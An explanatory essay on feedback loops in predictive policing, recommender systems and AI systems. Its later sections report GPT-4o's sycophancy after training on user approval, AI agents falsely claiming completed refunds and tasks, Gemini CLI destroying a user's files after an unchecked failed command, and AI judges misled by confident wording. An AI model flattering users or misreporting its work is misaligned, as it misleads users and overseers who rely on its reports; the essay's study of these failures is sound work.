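Brantingham and colleagues used the Los Angeles trial to test whether the formula's maps led police to arrest more Black and Latino people. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days when police used the formula's maps and the trial's other days, either across whole divisions or inside the marked squares. Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on the formula's days. Inside the squares, however, police made about twice as many arrests on those days.

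The researchers attribute this to higher crime in those squares. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same under both maps in two divisions, and lower under the formula's map in the third. Their explanation is plausible, since officers spent similar amounts of time in both kinds of square. But arrests per recorded crime could not reveal a feedback loop. If officers record 100 crimes in a square and make ten arrests, and extra attention then uncovers another 100 crimes and leads to ten more arrests, the rate stays at 10%.

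The trial shows that using the formula's map instead of an analyst's had no detectable effect on the racial make-up of that day's arrests. It could not detect a slow loop, because crimes from both kinds of day entered the same police records, which both the formula and the analysts used to draw later maps. A loop would therefore have affected both groups of days, and comparing them would not have revealed it. The longest of the three experiments also lasted only 239 days, so even on its last day, about a third of the formula's 365 days of data came from before it began.

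The comparison would also have missed any bias that both maps shared from the start. Brantingham and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether arrests were already biased, and that stops and searches without an arrest might have increased. They limit their conclusion to a formula that uses reports of burglary and vehicle crime, and write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department used arrests or discretionary offences instead. PredPol's founders and its critics largely agree on this point, but they differ over how much of the data in actual use comes from police activity. In Pittsburgh, officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hotspot patrols, so a feedback loop that ran through arrests alone would have had almost no data.

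### A chance change of map

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied what happens inside the squares that PredPol tells officers to patrol, using a change that came about almost by chance. An unnamed American jurisdiction with over a million people used PredPol to direct daytime patrols. Until 20 November 2019, the software used records of car burglary, vehicle theft, robbery, assault and gunfire. The police then added burglaries of homes and businesses, which changed the map. PredPol kept calculating the old map in the background, so Jabri could compare squares officers had been told to patrol with squares they would have been told to patrol without the change.

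The patrols prevented about three serious property or violent crimes per 1,000 marked squares, and Jabri found no sign that the crime moved to neighbouring squares. Recorded traffic incidents seem to have increased, though the evidence for this is weaker. Racial gaps in arrests widened. Arrests of White people for serious violent crimes fell without a matching fall for Black people, and police appear to have arrested more Black people in traffic incidents.

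Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes the formula uses. If patrols prevent robberies, a formula that uses robbery records will later rank the same square lower, and may move officers away even though they were preventing robberies there. If patrols lead to more recorded traffic offences, a formula that uses those records will direct officers back to the square. This jurisdiction's formula did not use traffic records, so the second loop could not form there. Jabri's results support both the critics' account of how patrols change the records and PredPol's decision to leave some records out.

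### Predictions that nobody followed

All of these effects occur only if officers follow the map. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* describes how police in Plainfield, New Jersey, apparently did not. The Markup's journalists had found predictions for dozens of departments on an unprotected server belonging to PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Plainfield gave them its crime reports and a log of officers' visits. Between 25 February and 18 December 2018, officers visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and the department said those visits were coincidences.

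That left 23,631 predictions that patrols could not have affected. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime in type, place and shift.

This figure is low partly because the software made about 80 predictions a day, while Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period, or just over one a day. Even if each crime had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4%. The share of crimes that the software predicted is more informative. The Markup puts it at 34 of the 336, or 10%, and judges the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map. A precise comparison would require knowing how much of the city the marked squares covered. Mohler and colleagues did account for area in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, where the formula's squares contained 4.7% of the target crimes on 1.3% of the land.

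A crime report is also only a signal of crime. A 2019 federal report found that 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police, so some predictions counted as failures may have been right about unreported crimes. Including those crimes would not change the result much. For robbery and aggravated assault, 32 of 5,722 predictions (0.6%) matched a report. If unreported crimes fell inside the squares as often as reported ones, the true rate would be about 1.4%.

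Plainfield may not have been unusual. In data that 11 other departments gave The Markup, arrest rates in the marked areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. Either officers often ignored the predictions, or their visits rarely led to arrests. The forecasts can be biased even where no feedback loop forms. Across 38 jurisdictions, the software disproportionately marked areas with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. Geolitica was due to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which hired its engineers, said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

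### From marked squares to flagged drivers

Some newer systems pick out people or vehicles instead of places. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the US Border Patrol was recording number plates across the country and using an algorithm to flag drivers whose routes looked suspicious. Agents could then alert local police, who often stopped the car for a minor offence such as speeding. In Britain, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) considers both hotspot maps and software that recommends stops and searches, and warns that arrests are a poor proxy for offending.

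A flag on a driver has the same weakness as a bank's credit score, because police learn what is in a car only if they stop it. Suppose they find contraband in 5 of every 100 flagged cars. That would be impressive if random stops on the same road found it in 1 of every 100 cars, but the flags would be worthless if random stops also found it in 5. An officer who expects to find something may also search harder, which would raise the flags' success rate. Brantingham and colleagues mention a similar concern about marked squares, where officers may be more alert and treat the people they meet differently.

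People disagree about whether a computer's flag should count as a reason to suspect someone. American police generally need "reasonable suspicion", based on specific facts, to stop someone. Brantingham and colleagues cite legal scholars who doubt that this rule offers much protection when the data behind the suspicion are biased. A flag could count as evidence only if police knew how often similar flags had been wrong, which requires a record of every stop that found nothing.

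### The data that would settle the dispute

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) finds that incident records in American national crime databases give little information about why a reported offence did not lead to an arrest, and too little to correct for a particular biased police practice. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing an area's records with those of similar areas to find places where reporting looks unusual. It cautions that such a difference is not an estimate of the crime missing from the records.

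A city that wanted to test for the loop would need to collect four things:

- a log of where officers went and for how long, both inside and outside the marked squares
- a note on each crime record of whether a resident reported it or an officer discovered it
- a record of every stop and search, including those that found nothing
- a repeated survey of victims that asks where each crime happened.

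Plainfield's log covered only visits to the marked squares, and its crime reports did not distinguish residents' calls from officers' discoveries.

The city would also need a different kind of trial from the one in Los Angeles. It could randomly assign whole districts to several years of patrols that either follow the software or keep a fixed schedule. The software would use only records from the districts where patrols follow it, so that any loop could build up there without affecting the others. If discovered crimes rose in the squares where the software sent more patrols, while victims there reported no more crime to the survey than victims elsewhere, the loop would be real. If both figures rose, the software would be following a true increase in crime. If both fell compared with the other districts, deterrence would be the stronger effect.

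## Recommender systems and predictions that change what they predict

A video service predicts how long a visitor will watch each video and gives the most prominent places to the videos with the longest predicted watch times. Visitors watch those videos for longer, partly because of where they appear, and the service trains its next model on that viewing. The main fault here is influence, because the prediction changes how long people watch, whereas a patrol map mostly changes which crimes enter the records.

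*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative when deploying it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, when a bank forecasts that a borrower will default and charges a high interest rate as a result, the rate makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a navigation service recommends a clear road and drivers then fill it.

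### Accurate about its own effects

Designers of a machine-learning model usually look for the version that makes the smallest error on a fixed set of data. A performative model has no fixed set, because each version produces its own. Perdomo and colleagues write *D*(*θ*) for the data that result from using a model with settings *θ*, and *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) for the model's error on a case *Z*. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the data that its own use produces:

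PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it fits the data its own use produces at least as well as any other model does. The paper uses a biased coin to show that these can be different models.

The same arithmetic applies to clicks. Suppose a service offers music videos (*X* = 1) and lectures (*X* = −1). Its model predicts that a visitor will click with probability ½ + *θX*, while the true probability is ½ + 0.2*X* + 0.2*θX*. The last term is the model's influence on visitors, which grows with its prediction. Without that influence, visitors would click on 70% of music videos and 30% of lectures.

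| Model | *θ* | Predicted clicks on music | Actual clicks on music | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the service made recommendations | 0.200 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable point | 0.250 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions match what happens, but they cause five of the 75 percentage points they predict. The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, but they have the smallest error because the exaggeration pushes visitors towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Neither model shows that 70% of visitors would have clicked anyway.

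Retraining in this example moves *θ* from 0.2 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and so on towards 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles in this way if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have one clear minimum) and a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

### Hardt's retraining rule

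That guarantee covers weak influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the model's influence is stronger than everything else. The answer depends on five quantities:

- *f*ₜ is the model's prediction of a video's watch time in training round *t*.
- *f*∗ is the stable signal, the part of a video's appeal that does not depend on the model. Hardt suggests that it might represent the video's quality.
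- *α* is the strength of the stable signal, and is above zero.
- *β* is the model's influence, or how much the average watch time rises when the prediction rises by one unit.
- *δ* is a penalty on large predictions, which the service chooses. It is zero or more.

While the service uses *f*ₜ, a video's average watch time is *m* = *αf*∗ + *βf*ₜ. Training then chooses the new prediction *a* that minimises the squared error plus the penalty, (*a* − *m*)² + *δa*². The slope of this expression is 2(*a* − *m*) + 2*δa*, which is zero when *a* = *m*/(1 + *δ*). The retraining rule is therefore

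*f*ₜ₊₁ = (*αf*∗ + *βf*ₜ)/(1 + *δ*).

To find the stable point, set *f*ₜ₊₁ equal to *f*ₜ and solve, which gives

*f* = *αf*∗/(1 + *δ* − *β*).

Each round multiplies the distance from this point by *β*/(1 + *δ*), so retraining converges whenever *β* lies between −(1 + *δ*) and 1 + *δ*.

Suppose that *α* = 1, *β* = 0.5 and there is no penalty, and that without the model's influence people would watch one video for 10 minutes and another for 6. Starting from zero, the predictions for the first video go 10, 15, 17.5 and on towards 20, and those for the second go towards 12. Both approach twice the true figure, so the model overestimates how long people would watch unprompted but still ranks the videos correctly. This is what Hardt means by recovering the *direction* of the stable signal, since all the predictions are the same multiple of it.

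The result holds even when the model's influence is very strong. If the display ranking accounts for 90% of a click and quality for 10%, repeated retraining still brings the predictions to quality, though their distance from it shrinks by only a tenth each round and takes 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its starting size. If *β* is 1.5, predictions without a penalty grow without limit, but with a penalty of *δ* = 1 they settle at twice *αf*∗. Machine-learning engineers normally add such a penalty to keep a model from fitting noise in its training data, and Hardt also uses it to restrain the model's influence. A service that needs only a ranking can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, which works for any positive *β*.

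Hardt's main results assume that each round provides unlimited data and that every kind of video keeps some audience. A service can show lectures a thousand times less often than music without changing the answer. If it stops showing them, however, it learns nothing more about them, just as the lender learns nothing more about a group it refuses entirely.

### When influence differs from item to item

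The ranking stays the same because *β* is the same for every video. In practice, people may search for a documentary by name and watch it wherever it appears, but watch a short clip mainly because it plays automatically. Hardt extends the rule to such cases by giving each item its own influence, and notes that the stable point then need not align with the stable signal. To see how large the mismatch can be, suppose the documentary has an intrinsic value of 1.0 and an influence of 0.2, and the clip has a value of 0.6 and an influence of 0.6, with no penalty.

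| Training round | Prediction for the documentary | Prediction for the clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| Stable point | 1.0/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 | 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.50 |

The first model ranks the videos correctly, but by the fourth round the order has reversed. The service's accuracy figures would not show this, because at the stable point it predicts watch times of 1.25 and 1.50, which is exactly how long people watch on average.

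A penalty above 0.2 restores the right order. With *δ* = 1, the predictions settle at 0.56 for the documentary and 0.43 for the clip. But people then watch for twice as long as predicted, so an engineer who chose the penalty that gave the most accurate forecasts would set it to zero and bring back the wrong ranking. Choosing a good penalty requires some knowledge of the intrinsic values, which the service lacks.

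Hardt offers a way to get that knowledge from the retraining itself. The documentary's prediction rises by 0.20 between the first and second rounds and by 0.04 between the second and third. Dividing the second change by the first gives 0.2, which is the influence. Subtracting 0.2 times the first prediction from the second leaves 1.2 − 0.2, or 1.0, which is the intrinsic value. For the clip, the same steps give 0.6 for both. The model's past predictions can therefore be used to separate influence from intrinsic value, provided that the assumed formula is correct and nothing else changes in the meantime. Hardt shows that the ratio no longer isolates the influence if either quantity drifts between rounds. Random variation is also a problem, because the changes shrink as the model settles and noise then makes their ratio unreliable.

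Even perfect recovery of the stable signal, which is whatever makes people watch regardless of the model, would not correct mismeasurement. An alarming headline can make people watch as reliably as a good film can. Hardt's result addresses one fault in a recommender's data, and the service still needs another way to find out whether watching a video was worth people's time.

### Do recommendations make people more alike?

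Critics of recommender systems have long suspected that the feedback loop between a model and its users narrows what people consume. Platforms rarely let outsiders run experiments on them, so most of the evidence comes from simulations.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Each user chose one item at a time, based on a good but imperfect idea of what they would enjoy and the order in which the system listed the items. Because the researchers had set the tastes, they could compare each algorithm with an ideal one based on the exact value of each item to each user. They measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. Two people who have each watched ten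 videos, five of them in common, score 5/15, or 33%.

When the team trained the algorithms only once, users became slightly more alike and then returned to the level of similarity that the ideal algorithm produced. When the team retrained them in every round, every algorithm except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal one did, with no corresponding gain in value. Users who got the least value relative to the ideal had generally become the most similar to their nearest neighbour. People with similar tastes should see similar things, so similarity beyond the ideal level is a better measure of harm than total similarity.

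*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulated 20 rounds of recommendation, starting from real film ratings by 6,040 people. All three algorithms tested increasingly favoured popular films. Women, who made up 28% of the users, drifted further from their original mix of genres than men did, and towards a mix that men's ratings had dominated from the start. The researchers stress that this drift was in the system's representation of users' tastes, and that the tastes themselves might not have changed. If they hadn't, the system would be recommending films to people who no longer matched its description of them.

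Newer simulations use more realistic data and find no single effect. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers to simulate two more years of shopping. They varied the adoption rate, the probability that a customer picks from the recommended list instead of choosing alone. Full adoption, compared with none, raised the similarity between customers by up to 110% with the LightGCN algorithm and lowered it by up to 33% with NeuMF. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular items, while NeuMF increased purchases across the whole range.

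*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) compared eight algorithms on Amazon purchases and on listening records from the music site Last.fm. On the Amazon data, three algorithms more than doubled the similarity between customers as adoption went from zero to full. On the Last.fm data, no algorithm raised the similarity between listeners by more than about 15%, probably because listeners had far more artists to choose from and shared fewer of them at the start.

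The second study also corrects a conclusion of the first. In the 2025 simulations, individuals bought a more varied mix of goods as adoption rose, but that comparison used only the end of each run. When Barlacchi and colleagues followed each run month by month, they found that the variety in an individual's consumption fell steadily at every adoption rate. Customers who more often followed recommendations started with more variety and then lost it in much the same way as the others.

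If variety also falls when nobody follows recommendations, the recommender cannot be the only cause. The simulated customers' own habits probably contribute, because 40% of the items they considered when choosing alone were ones they had often bought before, and another 40% were popular with everyone. Past purchases therefore influence later ones through the shoppers' habits as well as through the recommender. Neither of the newer studies measures how much customers valued what they bought, so the claim that people lose value rests mainly on the older simulation, in which the customers' tastes were invented.

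### Correcting for what the system chose to show

Most of the ratings a recommender receives are for items it recommended. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives the example of two people who both like drama, while one also likes horror and the other science fiction. If the system recommends drama first, both people rate it highly, so the system recommends more drama and never learns how their tastes differ.

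Their correction weights each rating by one over the probability that the system would make that recommendation, given what it had inferred so far. Weighting crime records by their inclusion probability follows the same idea. Suppose a service shows an action film to 90 of 100 action fans, who rate it 5, and to 10 of 100 other viewers, who rate it 2. The plain average is 4.7. The correction weights each fan's rating by 1/0.9 and each other viewer's by 1/0.1, so that each group counts as 100 people. The average then falls to 3.5, which is what the service would have found by showing the film to everyone.

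The basic method fails if some recommendations have no chance of occurring, because one over zero is infinite. Many services never recommend the same item to the same person twice, which creates exactly this problem. Krauth and colleagues get around it by borrowing ratings from other rounds, which requires three assumptions:

- Every pairing of a user and an item had some chance of occurring in at least one round.
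- A user's response to an item stays the same over time.
- Recommending one item does not affect ratings of other items or by other users in the same round.

In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.001 to 1.818, a modest gain of about 9%. The best earlier method reached 1.896. The correction's effect on the sameness of users' recommendations varied. In a simulation based on real film ratings, it made them less alike. In the setting that Chaney and colleagues designed, it made them more alike, and so did training on randomly chosen items, which involves no feedback. Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback sometimes reduces sameness, and that the type of model and the amount of data can matter more than feedback.

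The correction accounts for selective observation. But it estimates how people respond to an item when the service recommends it, so the estimate includes any boost from the recommendation itself. It also assumes that people's responses stay constant, which rules out the possibility that months of recommendations change what someone likes. Measuring this kind of influence requires an experiment on people.

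### A campaign that told people to go to bed

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports such an experiment from a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. In the spring of 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos urging viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group and 2% of the second received a reminder.

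Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% in the group with the boosted reminders. Total use stayed almost 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the feed's ranking does not control, did not change.

The team's explanation resembles the example of the lender that never learns. The algorithm had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have liked them, so it had little evidence that they would. The campaign made it show them these videos, people responded, and the algorithm went on to show them more of the same kind. Changes in the feed fit this explanation. The types of video that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign gained the most. Games gained about 4% of their previous share, while videos about books lost more than 2%. These changes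 lasted through the following eight weeks.

The experiment randomised the reminders but not the algorithm's response to them, so it provides only indirect evidence about what caused the lasting effect. Because the platform's ranking takes account of the time of day, people who had got into the habit of watching later at night could have seen a different mix of videos even if the algorithm had not changed. To separate the effect of habit from that of the algorithm's response, the platform could have kept the campaign's data out of the algorithm's training for half of the users who received reminders. If late-night viewing had stayed high in that half too, habit would be the better explanation.

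Luo and colleagues also interpret the extra viewing as a sign that the algorithm matched people with videos they liked better. This inference is much less secure, because the main outcomes are hours of use and the kinds of video people saw and played. These records look the same whether a person lies awake watching clips they enjoy or cannot put the phone down. The platform had launched the campaign because it accepted that too much late-night viewing deprives people of sleep, so a rise in such viewing can hardly count as a benefit without other evidence. A survey of how users slept, or of whether they were glad to have stayed up, would have provided that evidence.

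### What people say and what they do

People's *stated preferences* are what they say they want, and their *revealed preferences* are what their behaviour suggests they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) measured both in young American adults. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much of each type they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but in the scrolling task they reacted to both about equally often.

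In interviews, the same people built a news feed for an imaginary user. Their feeds resembled a popularity-ranked feed less than random feeds did, and they put more trustworthy sources at the top. One participant recalled that liking a single conspiracy post had brought many similar ones.

The study's final sample had only 20 participants, and the researchers deliberately left out four people who showed no gap. It therefore describes how people explain the gap but doesn't estimate how common it is. People designing a feed for someone else may also apply ideals that they don't apply to themselves.

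Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's algorithm in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In early 2023 they recruited about 800 users and asked them about two sets of posts: those the algorithm had chosen for them and the most recent ones from the accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked posts largely by predicted reactions such as likes and replies. Its selection contained more angry political posts and more hostility towards the other political side than the most recent posts did. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its selection of political posts, so predicted reactions were a fair guide to what people wanted in general but not in politics, where they were a poor one.

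Those who trust behaviour more than surveys point out that people give up time to watch something, but give up nothing to answer a survey and may answer to make a good impression. Behavioural data also cover every user and every item. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can survey people about everything they see, and that answers about a few posts are hard to extend to the rest. Researchers who favour surveys argue that feeds provoke quick, automatic reactions and that people would choose differently if they stopped to think, so more behavioural data would only describe those reactions more precisely.

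Part of the disagreement is about values. If someone says they want less political outrage and then reads an hour of it, no measurement can settle whether the feed should follow what they said or what they did. But the sides also make different predictions that researchers could test. A platform could give people a month with a feed ranked by reactions and a month with one ranked by their survey answers, in random order, and then let them choose which to keep. If most kept the feed ranked by reactions, their survey answers were probably aspirations that they did not want a feed to enforce. If most kept the one ranked by survey answers, their clicks had been a misleading guide to what they wanted.

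If survey respondents overstate how much they like serious news by the same amount whichever feed they see, the error cancels when researchers compare two feeds. But if people are especially reluctant to admit that they enjoy angry political posts, the error does not cancel, and it could account for some of the difference in the Twitter audit.

Survey answers are still the better independent check on a system trained on behaviour, because more clicks cannot show whether clicks are a good signal. But the answers are not fully independent of the system. Perdomo and colleagues list recommendations that shape preferences among their examples of performativity, and someone whose tastes have changed after years of a particular feed will report the changed tastes. A platform could measure this effect by randomly assigning people to different rankings for a long period and then surveying them.

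The choice of measure can also affect the mix of political views in a feed. In the Twitter audit, ranking posts by users' survey answers reduced anger and hostility, but it also tended to remove posts from the other political side. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants' feeds mixed political viewpoints about as much as the popularity ranking did. Those participants had been asked to design a good feed as a whole, whereas the Twitter users had judged posts one at a time. People may want a balanced feed without wanting each opposing post in it, so the wording of a survey can change its results.

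### A chatbot trained on approval

Chatbots can have the same fault. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It published its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), using *sycophancy* to mean telling people what they want to hear.

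OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning, and for this update it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press under an answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It acknowledged that users' feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

A thumbs-up is a proxy for a good answer, much as watch time is a proxy for a worthwhile video. The reactions came from real users, but praise for a bad business plan can get a thumbs-up as easily as good advice can. A model trained on these reactions produces more of whatever got them, and the rising approval rate then looks like improvement. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account doesn't isolate how much the new reward contributed.

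OpenAI's tests before the release had similar weaknesses. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. That trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it was unlikely to expose the problem. None of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the figures and the users' reactions were positive. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let such concerns block a future release, even when trial results look good.

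## Software agents that take their own reports for facts

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release excess pressure. It then failed to close, according to *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued eight days later. Coolant kept escaping, and the operators didn't realise how much the reactor had lost. The indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The Institution of Chemical Engineers lists the lack of a true position indicator among the root causes and writes that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy".

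Relief valves had already failed to close seven times at plants of the same make. According to the American Nuclear Society, nobody modified or replaced the valve after those failures, and the plant got the light instead. Control Global's *What Caused the Three Mile Island Accident?* notes that no limit switch operated the light. A limit switch responds to the valve's position, so it would have shown the operators whether the valve had moved. In *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), the NRC told other plants to identify further signs of an open relief valve, such as the temperature of its discharge pipe. Hot water flowing through an open valve heats that pipe regardless of the command sent to the valve.

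### The loop of a tool-using agent

An AI agent that uses tools is a language model running in a loop. The model plans a step, calls a tool such as a command line or a booking system, reads the reply, adds it to its notes and plans again. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, when the database contains no record of either. A report can replace the fact at every point in that agent's loop:

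| Step | What the agent has | The fact it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Notes on earlier steps | The present state of the booking |
| Call a tool | The refund command it wrote | What the booking system did |
| Read the reply | "Request accepted" | Whether the database contains a refund |
| Update the notes | "Refund issued" | The same, without the reply's exact wording |
| Answer the customer | "Your refund is on its way" | Whether the money will arrive |

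The tool's reply comes from outside the model, so it can contradict what the model expected. The model wrote the notes itself, so if it later reads them to find out whether the refund went through, it is in the same position as Roxanne, who checked her fuel gauge against a belief that came from the gauge.

### A missing folder

In July 2025, a product manager called Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through the command line, and lost the files he had given it. The account is Gupta's own. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July and links to his bug report, which includes what he says is the full session. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) and Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, describe the sequence:

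1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename a folder it was inside. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed.
3. It ran a `move` command for each file, with the missing folder as the destination. If nothing has the destination's name, Windows renames the file to that name. The first file therefore took the folder's name, the second file replaced the first, and so on until only the last one was left.
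4. It listed the original folder, found no files there and declared this stage complete.
5. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the moves. The agent tried to recover the files from a folder that had never existed, and then announced that it had lost his data.

The apparent check in the fourth step could not have failed, because the original folder would be empty whether the files had reached the new folder or overwritten one another. Listing the contents of the destination folder would have shown which had happened.

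Gupta blames the lack of a *read-after-write check*. After making a change, the agent should use a separate command to read what it changed and compare the result with what it intended. Listing the directory after `mkdir` would have shown that the folder didn't exist before any files were lost.

Gemini's explanation that `mkdir` "likely failed silently" was a guess. A commenter in the forum thread *Another AI fail* objected that moving a file into a missing folder produces an error and deletes nothing. That is true when the command marks the destination as a folder, for example with a slash at the end. With a bare name, the usual Unix command, too, renames the file, so Gupta's explanation is plausible.

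### How often agents report success falsely

Advani uses the term *false success* for an agent's claim to have completed a task when the state of the system shows that it has not. The study's first dataset contains 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. One program plays the customer, and another compares the final state of the system with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 runs.

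Advani sorted these failures by the agent's closing message. He counted phrases such as "successfully" as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were labeled ambiguous. A human reviewer agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
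|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These percentages are shares of failed runs, but a customer would rather know how often a claim of success is false. If every successful run also ended with such a claim, about 12% of claims in the airline and retail runs were false, compared with 0.4% in telecom.

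In telecom, the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently, while in the other two domains only the agent can change the records. Advani suggests that having this second party suppresses false success, but treats this as a hypothesis because the study has only one such domain, with 15 false successes. Troubleshooting a phone also differs from refunding a ticket in other ways. The list of phrases leans towards bookings and refunds, so it may have missed some false claims in telecom. But counting every ambiguous telecom failure as a false success would raise the share to only 21%, less than half the share in the airline domain.

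The second set comes from AppWorld, where agents write code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Advani studied 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had recorded a status. It had written "success" in 75.8% of them, ranging from 88% for the easiest tasks to 70% for the hardest.

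The 75.8% applies to only two of the four agent designs in the data. Advani excluded the other two because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome, so their status was useless as evidence. The remaining two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those reports (71%) were false.

The two sets of runs also come from models of different ages. The customer-service runs come from eight models of late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The AppWorld runs come from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are about two years older. The higher figure for coding agents may therefore be due as much to weaker models as to the different kind of work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so neither figure describes current ones.

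The rate of false success also differed widely between models of similar age. Among the customer-service failures, it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it acts. Advani found that in these runs Qwen tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

### Asking another model to judge

Companies often monitor agents with an AI judge, a second language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani measured such judges by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

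Across five judges, each tested with several sets of instructions, the highest score on the customer-service runs was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 with the message, and 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. Regardless of the outcome, three of the judges rated runs with confident closing language as more complete than runs that admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

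The judges read the agent's record but could not query the database. Because they all relied on the same record, the agent's confident wording could mislead them all at once. Most of the judges, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, were old by 2026, so newer ones may do better.

The best judge scored 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weaker evidence about the judges than it seems. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the comparison was between false successes and honest failures, so the right answer was always no. A judge that answered no with equal confidence each time would have scored exactly 0.5.

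Advani also trained simple classifiers on runs with known outcomes, using counts of words and word pairs in the record. On customer-service tasks outside the training data, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83. If staff reviewed the 10% of runs that looked most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. Half of the classifier's warnings would be false alarms.

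The classifiers' 0.95 on AppWorld has the same problem as the judges' 0.54. It measures how well they separate false successes from honest failures, which an operator can already do by reading the agent's reported status. The 0.83 is more useful because it concerns claims that look alike and differ only in whether they are true.

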